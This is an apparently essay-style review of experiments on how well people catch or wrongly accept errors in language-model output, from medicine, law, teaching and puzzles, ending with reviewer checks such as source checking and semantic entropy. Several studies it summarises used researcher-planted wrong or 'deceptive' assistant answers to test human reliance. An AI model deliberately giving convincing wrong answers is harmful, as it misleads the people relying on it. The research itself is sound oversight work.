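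A discharge summary tells a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Raghu Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) compared the narrative sections written by physicians with ones that GPT-4 Turbo produced for the same 100 hospital stays. Hospital doctors checked both against the full clinical notes without knowing which was which. Two doctors reviewed each case, and a third merged their duplicate findings.

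| Average per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm per error (0–7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary (0–7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The physicians made nearly two errors per summary, and they added unsupported statements about as often as the model did. Some of the physicians' unsupported statements may have been true, because a doctor can know things about a patient that aren't in the notes. The model made more errors overall, and omissions accounted for about four-fifths of the difference. Reviewers rated the model's summaries as more coherent and concise but less comprehensive, and had no clear preference overall. Individually, the model's errors were no more dangerous than the physicians'. In the study's 2025 journal version,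 six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' could have caused permanent harm. The model's summaries scored worse on overall harm, though both averages were low.

A larger comparison, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), used a somewhat newer model, GPT-4o, in a Dutch hospital in April 2025. Clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing whether a physician or the model had written each one. The two versions scored about the same for correctness, and the model's were again less complete and more concise. Both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. Both hospitals used models that are now old, so the error counts are out of date. The large share of omissions may matter for longer, because someone who reads only the summary cannot see what it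 leaves out.

In *Edustories* (2026), Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues asked five education specialists and six open models to judge how well teachers' responses to difficult classroom situations had worked. The specialists were right 57% to 64% of the time and the models 46% to 58%. The specialists mostly erred by mistaking failures for short-term successes, while the models had trouble telling short-term from lasting success. The models were small enough to run locally, so the study shows little about how the best systems would do.

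Gong and colleagues asked 48 management journal editors and board members to sort research ideas into four tiers of journal. Their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 31.1% for 11 leading models and 25% for guessing. A journal's prestige is an imperfect measure of an idea's quality, so some of the answers counted as wrong may have been good judgement. But agreement between individual raters, which doesn't depend on that measure, was also barely above chance.

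### What people infer from a model's successes

A person who can solve hard equations can almost always add, but we can't safely infer the same about a model. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for people, but its success had no relation to how hard people found a problem. Participants asked to predict its performance still expected it to do better on problems that people find easy. They lost more confidence after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one.

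In a second experiment, people were right on 78% of easy tasks and 23% of hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard tasks. Participants chose between a person and the AI 60 times and saw the result each time. Even so, 34% ended up assigning every task to the AI when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the same AI appeared as a plain "black box".

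The inference can also make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents equally useless answers from a generally accurate parenting chatbot. Some answers were understandable misreadings, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others were further off the subject. Of the parents who saw the less related answers, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable misreadings.

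Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, explain how a more capable model can give more wrong answers when people use it. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user may correctly limit the first to arithmetic, where it is always right. After seeing the second do multivariable calculus, the user may give it all three kinds of question. If the three are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong, even though it can do everything the first model can.

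To see how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 cases in which someone predicted a model's success on one question, saw how it did on another, and could then revise the prediction. They trained a small language model on these cases to estimate what people would expect, and compared the estimates with the real results of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model when more than 50% confident, but worst for a user who required 99% confidence, because seeing it succeed on some questions made people too confident about others. This evidence is suggestive, since the differences at the 99% level were small (0.379 for GPT-4 against 0.392 for the best model) and the expectations were estimates. The models are also now old.

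People expect AI to differ somewhat from humans. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, predictions for ChatGPT depended on human difficulty about half as strongly as predictions for another person. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical track records labelled as coming from an AI, a human forecaster or a random device, and past success raised expectations most for the human. But people still seem to underestimate the difference. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants' predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer on average to human choices than to GPT-4o's own.

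### Checks designed for human errors

Professional exams concentrate on difficult material because a candidate who masters it can usually do the routine work too. An organisation assessing a model has to test the routine work itself, using several versions of each task and running each more than once. A model's licensing exam result is evidence that it can answer exam questions, but much weaker evidence that it can count the tablets in a photograph.

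Spot checks are also less useful with models. If 2% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain no errors about 67% of the time, whoever wrote them. An error by a person at least suggests where to look for more, because the same misunderstanding probably affected similar work, but a model that gets one question wrong may get similar ones right. It makes more sense to sample the kinds of task known to cause trouble, such as readings from images, counts, probabilities and recent science. Checking only the same part of every document is risky too, since *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* suggests that different types of error may occur in different places. To find omissions, the checker has to start from the source and work out what the summary should include.

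A second opinion helps when the second person is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistake. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways, which people would not tolerate. That can catch errors that vary between attempts, but GPT-6.2 Astra mostly repeated its errors when the prompt stayed the same. Another company's model is not a fully independent check either, because in medical genetics different model families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Human experts disagree more, so any one of them is less reliable, but their agreement is more informative. If several models give the same count of overlapping keys on a ring, having a person look at the picture is still a better check than asking one more model.

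## How well people tell right answers from wrong ones

Misjudging where a model will fail would matter less if people could spot a wrong answer by reading it. Most experiments on error detection report accuracy, the share of questions people end up getting right, rather than the detection rate, the share of the model's errors they catch. Accuracy also depends on how often the model is right and on what people would have answered by themselves, so it can rise while people miss most of the errors.

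### Judging an answer by its explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to read 40 model answers each, with explanations, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models are old, and the team chose questions across the full range of the models' confidence, including many hard ones. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions.

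The team then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50% and perfect judgement 100%. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations reached 59% to 60%. The probabilities inside the models, which participants could not see, reached 75% to 78%. If the estimates follow normal curves, such a share converts to the d′ of signal detection theory by

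d′ = √2 × z(share),

which gives about 0.3 for the people and about 1 for the models. The models therefore held usable information about which answers were doubtful, and very little of it reached the reader through the explanation.

A second experiment compared explanations of about 100 words, explanations of about 30 words, and bare answers with only a phrase indicating how sure the model was. The longer the explanation, the more likely people thought the answer was to be right, but they became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones (54% for long explanations, 57% for bare answers). These readers mostly lacked specialist knowledge, and the extra text reassured them without helping them spot flaws. They did lower their estimates when the model expressed doubt.

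On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, the model's answer had been right 39% of the time, and their replacement was right 33% of the time. Since the models were right about half the time overall, these figures imply that participants rejected roughly 22% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones, which again gives a d′ of about 0.3. They were slightly better than chance at spotting wrong answers, but their changes lowered accuracy. A reviewer who looks up the answers they reject could still benefit from that small ability, but these participants could rely only on their own knowledge.

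### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments at the Wharton School with puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

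Participants worked on seven such puzzles, and most participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a short rationale, to the rest. Shaw and Nave set this error rate themselves, so it does not show how often GPT-4o normally fails. But the planted errors are good examples of convincingly wrong answers, because many people reach the same answers on their own.

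The first experiment was run in a laboratory with 359 people, 238 of whom could use the chatbot. Those 238 consulted it on just over half the puzzles. They followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The table shows what these and the later figures imply for people who consulted the chatbot.

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
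| First experiment | 20% | 7% | 0.6 |
| Second, no time limit | 25% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 28% | 33% | −0.1 |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 20% | 12% | 0.3 |
| Third, reward and feedback | 42% | 8% | 1.2 |

With 30 seconds per puzzle, people departed from right answers slightly more often than from wrong ones, although running out of time may account for some of those cases. Participants in the bottom row earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They caught twice as many errors as the control group and rejected fewer right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They still followed wrong answers more often than not. Because they received both the reward and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. In most jobs, a reviewer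 might get the reward but would rarely get immediate feedback.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that someone adopts the AI's answer with little scrutiny. It was more common among people who trusted AI more and less common among those who scored higher on a short intelligence test. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. People who had already solved a puzzle also had less reason to open the chatbot, so the detection rates describe a group that probably included many who were stuck. But even someone who is stuck can check the answer, at least on a puzzle like the bat and ball, because adding $0.10 and $1.10 takes a few seconds. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw described the experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" and not a complete map of how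 people use AI.

The same experiment shows that accuracy can be a poor measure of how well people detect wrong answers. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The average of the last two figures is 51.3%, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time still raised accuracy by more than five points, even though people who consulted it usually missed its errors. It would have helped as long as it was right on more than about 36% of puzzles. An employer who measured only the final results would conclude that the arrangement was working well. The participants seem to have thought so too. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% without the chatbot, and it did not fall reliably among those given more wrong answers.

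### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who cannot judge an answer can leave the question open instead of accepting or rejecting it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, led from the University of Milano-Bicocca, that tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do this. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could decline any of them.

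The team chose details that online text seldom mentions so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would fail, and it got almost all of the questions wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often got them right, except for one about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. The results therefore show how people respond to wrong advice, not how much a typical chatbot would lower someone's score in a film quiz.

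In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. Across the three later experiments, when no money was at stake, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. The number of correct answers would not have fallen if people had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, so some must have dropped an answer they knew or could have worked out.

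In several of the experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

| Last experiment | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI, no money | 1% | 7% | 92% |
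| No AI, money | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI, money | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Financial incentives doubled the share of right answers among people who saw the AI's advice, but these people still answered most questions wrong. At these rates, an average participant would lose about 4 cents over the six questions without AI and about 39 cents with it, but would lose nothing by declining all six.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people feel they need to know less before responding when they see a fluent answer. A simpler explanation is that participants reasonably expected a chatbot to know about films. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they do not show whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

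In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos they could watch, with an AI assistant available to help. In the last round, a deceptive assistant replaced the normal one without notice. When people answered without watching the relevant part of the video, their accuracy fell to around 20%. These answers made up 45% of the total for short videos and 60% for long ones. After rounds with a helpful assistant, many people evidently saw no reason to check.

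### Research that finds only support

People who do check may still search in the wrong way. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation from the invented language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, they gave a final estimate.

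GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, or 75%. The participants' final accuracy was 74%, and a second group that also had research suggestions from GPT-4 reached 73%. Participants spent about 16 hours each on research but did no better than if they had accepted every answer without reading it.

Doing research mostly made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, though the increase was larger when it was right. Their notes suggest that this happened because many of them treated a failure to find contradicting information as support. One, who had become more confident in a wrong answer about surgery or law, wrote that nothing had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". A layperson who searches this way will accept a wrong answer unless something contradicts it, and the supporting claims they look up will often be true. The claims in a convincingly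 wrong answer may all be accurate except the one that connects them to the conclusion.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. Even a careful researcher will sometimes find misleading evidence and become more confident in something false. Over many wrong answers, however, sound research should lower confidence on average, and here the research raised it. This supports their explanation, but only 12 of the questions had wrong answers, and the online material on those topics may have misled laypeople. The experiment also had no group that did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer, so it is unclear how much of the error came from seeing it.

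The team also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone, a result known as complementarity. This doesn't necessarily mean that people detected the model's errors. On the factual questions, participants who ended up right had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a simple policy of answering when you know and otherwise accepting what the model says. That policy can do better than either the person or the model alone without anyone spotting an error in the model's reasoning. The gain comes from facts that the person knows and the model doesn't, so it shrinks as the model learns more.

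Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment with questions that few participants could answer unaided, which removed most of that advantage. People who could chat freely with a model were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that reading arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong.

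### Whether expertise helps

All these participants were judging matters outside their own work. Experts can often compare an answer with their own reading of the evidence, which makes errors easier to see, though less so than one would hope.

The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. For each one they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

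| Radiologists | Accuracy with a right suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see little benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced. But even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time, although they read mammograms for a living. These figures show how strongly wrong suggestions can influence readers, but they do not predict error rates in a clinic. The suggestions were wrong on 30% of images, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product, and reading 50 mammograms for a study carries no risk to a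 patient.

Another medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), reports similar results from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct advice made them about ten times as likely to make an accurate decision, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often.

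Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describe an experiment in which they had 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each review ten past intensive-care cases and rate their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. Some saw an AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency attention. When this estimate was most accurate, they performed 53% to 67% better than without it. When it was most misleading, they performed 96% to 120% worse. Nurses without AI easily handled some of the cases the algorithm got most wrong, but those who saw its misleading estimates consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. The experiment tested percentages from a prediction system rather than written answers from a chatbot, and nearly all the participants were students. It does show that having the right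 skills is not enough, because misleading estimates changed how nurses assessed patients they could otherwise assess well.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar effect in office work in a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants. On one business problem, designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better work. The experiment measured the effect of using GPT-4 on a problem it was expected to get wrong, but not how often consultants meet such problems.

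Unlike these experiments, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) compared AI advice with identical advice from a person. Each of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers saw a student's exercise with five answers, a checklist showing which were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. In one version four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh. In the other, one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was generous. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI had. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

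| Average distance from the fair mark | Mark attributed to a colleague | Mark attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Generous mark | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label had an effect of 0.30 points on harsh marks, or 22% of the distance when the marks carried a colleague's name. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. The label made no reliable difference for generous marks.

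The AI label matters less than the rest of the table. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair mark in every case. On average, teachers were still roughly 1.5 points or more away, whoever had supposedly given the 5, even though they could work out the fair mark by counting with the checklist. Some of this may be deliberate, since a teacher can think that a struggling student deserves more than 2. But the tendency to stay near a number that someone else has supplied is evidently strong even without AI, and the AI label increased it in only one of the two situations.

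In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that people take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for that is weak. The researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and the teachers rated the supposed AI as less able than the supposed colleague even when the mark was harsh. The label had a clear effect only among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Megalokonomou calls this "counterintuitive and concerning", but the paper's claim is more cautious because some of the estimates for these groups overlap with those for their comparison groups.

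In the mammogram, nursing and grading experiments, the experts had the evidence in front of them, and most could probably have judged better without the advice. Their expertise protects them only if they apply it to the evidence before they see the advice, or despite having seen it.

### Rejecting right answers

Other experiments found that experts benefited too little from good AI advice, so these results don't necessarily mean that people should trust AI less. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases for an hour. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. If the physicians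 with access had been able to adopt the model's good suggestions, they should have scored much higher than 76%.

The trial does not count false alarms, though. A physician who never asked the model the right question would score as badly as one who read the right diagnosis and dismissed it, and it is hard to tell from a score on written cases which of these happened. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later randomised trial of GPT-4 in patient-care tasks did find a modest improvement.

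*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence from professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but information about the patient that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of their own reading. A radiologist and an AI that look at the same image will often be misled by the same shadow, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests.

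This can be true even though radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed wrong suggestions most of the time. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much weight radiologists gave to predictions in general, while Dratsch and colleagues looked at what happened when a suggestion was wrong. People who cannot tell good advice from bad can rely too little on the good and too much on the bad. Shaw and Nave's participants made both mistakes in the same sitting. Distrusting every answer more would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones.

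People's trust in AI advice may also depend on what the advice says. The Greek teachers were more accepting of a harsh mark from an AI, but *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports, in its title, the opposite reaction to accusations from an AI. The level of trust found in one task may therefore not hold in others.

False alarms also arise when the reviewer's own answer is wrong. For *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. It got 49 right, but several of those answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes. If there were, for example, three such cases, the first round of marking would have rejected four answers, three of them correct, even though the false-alarm rate was only 3 in 49, or 6%.

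### Nearly correct answers

Almost all these experiments used questions with one short answer that was either right or wrong, such as the price of a ball or a choice between two answers to a legal question. This makes detection easy to score, but it leaves out nearly correct answers. Results from a film quiz don't show how often an accountant would notice one wrong figure in an otherwise sound report.

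The difference is more than one of difficulty. A long answer can contain several errors, and then "detecting" it can mean two things. The hospital summaries by GPT-4 Turbo that Williams and colleagues examined had almost three errors each on average. Suppose that a summary has exactly three, and that a doctor has a 20% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The chance of noticing at least one is

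1 − 0.8³ = 49%,

and the chance of noticing all three is

0.2³ = 0.8%.

The doctor detects about half of the faulty summaries by the first measure, but almost every summary still goes out with an error by the second. A doctor who has just corrected one mistake may feel that the checking is done. The 20% rate comes from puzzle-solvers and is used for illustration, because no experiment here measured the rate for doctors reading summaries at work.

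Ordinary work also differs from these experiments in ways that can make errors either harder or easier to catch. In the tests with language models, the experimenters made between a quarter and nearly all of the AI's answers wrong, because a study with one error in a hundred answers would need an enormous number of participants. Reviewers at work often see far fewer errors, so they have less practice and less reason to look. But they can ask a colleague, and they may know the subject, have the source documents, and lose a client if they make a mistake. Most of the participants here didn't know the material and had a few cents at stake. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study, who could run the code, caught more than half of the wrong programs, a higher rate than people achieved by reading explanations.

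The marking experiment comes closest to covering nearly correct answers, because it recorded how much each teacher changed the mark as well as whether the final mark was right. Under strict scoring, a teacher who raised the unfair 5 to a 7 has failed, even though the student, who deserved an 8, has recovered two of the three missing points.

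## Checks a reviewer can run, and which errors each one catches

Reviewers' checks range from looking for contradictions in an answer to having a computer check a proof. The table lists eight checks, ordered roughly from least to most effort. The order varies with the task, since running existing tests takes seconds while writing good ones can take longer than writing the program.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Skill it needs |
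|---|---|---|---|
| Reading for sense | Absurd values, answers to a different question | Plausible errors, most omissions | Some knowledge of the subject |
| Checking internal consistency | Contradictions, totals that don't add up | A mistake that runs through the whole answer | Careful reading, simple arithmetic |
| Splitting the answer into claims | A false claim among true ones | Omissions | Separating facts from inferences |
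| Checking sources | Invented sources, sources that don't support the claim | Faulty reasoning, errors in the source | Access to the source and the ability to understand it |
| Asking again and comparing | Errors that vary between attempts | Errors the model repeats | Recognising when two answers mean the same |
| Solving the problem independently | Most errors, including repeated ones and omissions | Mistakes the reviewer makes too | The ability to do the task |
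| Running code or tests | Failures on the cases tried | Untested cases, poor design | Programming, choosing revealing cases |
| Formal proof | Every violation of the proved statement | Anything outside that statement | Reading and writing formal statements |

### Reading the answer

Reading for sense means asking whether the answer is plausible and whether it addresses the question. How much this catches depends on what the reader knows. In the disease test, where 1% of people are ill, someone who knows that most positive results for rare diseases are false will doubt the reply of 90%, but nobody will doubt the nearly correct reply of 9.1% just by looking at it.

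Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied what experts notice when they read AI answers. Scientists asked an AI system questions about papers they had written, and the team sorted the faults in 68 answers into 20 patterns across seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine several papers, formatting problems and system failures. Ten other scientists then reviewed answers about their own papers, first commenting freely and then using a checklist based on the schema.

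Without the checklist, all ten scientists noticed that the system had misinterpreted something in their papers, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one noticed invented citation details, such as a wrong author or page number, and did so because the scientist's own name was wrong. With the checklist, eight found such details according to the paper's table, although its text lists only five. Looking at the answers a second time may explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it, because no other checklist item turned up errors for more than four scientists. The system ran on Mixtral-8x7B, an old and fairly small model, so the study shows little about how often current models make these errors. It does show that experts can overlook a false reference unless something prompts them to check it.

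A reviewer can catch some errors without expertise by comparing the answer with the question. One scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and received a mostly accurate account of their properties and uses instead. Omissions are harder to catch. These scientists could tell when the system had ignored a section of a paper because they had written it, and they worried that other readers would have no way of knowing.

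Checking internal consistency means comparing parts of the answer with each other, such as whether the percentages add up and whether the summary matches the body. Half the scientists found contradictions this way, including an answer that referred to "all three papers" when the system was working from four. This check suits non-specialists because it requires no outside source. But an answer can be consistent and wrong throughout. When asked about "BVI noise" (blade vortex interaction noise), the system expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" and based its explanation on that. Training on human approval can also remove the contradictions that would have warned a reader, as it did in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment.

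### Single claims and their sources

A long answer is easier to check as a list of separate claims. The reply "90%, since the test detects 90% of cases" makes a true claim, that the test detects 90% of people who are ill, and a false one, that 90% of people who test positive are ill. The word "since" adds a third claim, that the second follows from the first, which is also false. A reviewer who lists only the facts may confirm the detection rate and accept the conclusion too, so the list should include inferences.

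The list also helps a reviewer decide where to spend time. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a chapter from a guide for researchers, suggests verifying the 20% to 30% of citations that support a literature review's core argument and spot-checking the rest. This rule is sensible, though the chapter cites no experiment for it. Unsupported claims also tend to follow one another. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined long answers from open models of different sizes. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. A reviewer who finds one unsupported claim therefore has reason to check the claims that follow it, although these models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

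The quickest way to check a claim with a citation is to confirm that the source exists. Checking that the source supports the claim takes longer, because someone has to read it. Legal research shows why both checks are necessary. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and they reported the results in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a legal database, then give a language model the question and the documents they find. The team counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. By this definition, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, which was better than GPT-4 without a legal database but much worse than the vendors' advertising suggested.

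Two examples show how a citation to a real document can still mislead:

- Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. The rules exist, but the paragraph doesn't. A reviewer would have to look for the passage to discover this, because confirming that the document exists is not enough.
- Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from the *Casey* decision. *Casey* is a real case and it did use that standard, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. A reviewer could open the case, find the standard and still accept a wrong answer. Catching the error requires checking whether the decision is still good law.

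The tools' error rates may differ partly because their answers differ in length. LawNext (2024) reports that Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, and that the researchers thought longer answers were more likely to contain an error and took longer to check. If errors occurred independently at the same rate per word, Lexis's 17% error rate would rise to about 26% at Westlaw's length, which would account for a little over half of the gap between the two.

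LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the 2024 results outdated and says that legal tools now invent far less but still make mistakes. It also reports that LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations in the title of a blog post and later changed the word to "trustworthy". A court fined one lawyer $3,500 after he relied on the original claim. Even if that claim were true, it would guarantee only that the cited case exists, and the lawyer would still have to read it. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* describes an April 2026 ruling in which a court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The ruling is evidence that newer tools still produce errors that reach a court, but neither article measures how often.

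Checking a source can also go wrong. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for their own work. One searched a paper for "mind perception theory", the phrase in the chatbot's answer, and found the passage only after dropping "theory". Other researchers' searches also failed because the chatbot had paraphrased the source. Another researcher rejected a paper because the tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. Several found that sources with relevant titles did not support the answer, which the team calls an "illusion of relevance". Chatbots strengthened this illusion by opening their answers with a paraphrase of the researcher's question.

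Source checks do little to catch faulty reasoning. In the disease test example, a reviewer could confirm in a reliable journal that the test's detection rate was 90% and still not notice that the reply had answered the wrong question.

### Asking again

A model with no firm basis for an answer may give a different one when asked again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured this variation in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes answered correctly that the cancer drug sotorasib targets the protein variant KRAS G12C, and sometimes wrongly named G12D.

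Counting different wordings would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The method therefore works with meanings:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. The main experiments used ten answers.
2. Compare the answers in pairs. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which another language model or a specialised program decides.
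3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

The simplest version of the last step, which *HalluScan* (2026) writes out, is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers to the disease test are 9.2%, the entropy is 0. If seven are 9.2% and three are 90%, it is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3), or 0.61 with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum, 2.30. The measure does not indicate which answer is right, since seven replies of 90% and three of 9.2% would also give 0.61.

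Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. For earlier measures, the figure was about 69% or 70%. These results are out of date because they mostly come from open models from 2023, such as Llama 2, but the method is still a standard point of comparison.

The result depends on how the program groups the answers. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The program treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Grouping is also difficult when an answer is nearly correct. If the program groups 9.1% with 9.2%, it misses the error, but if it separates them, it may also flag harmless rounding.

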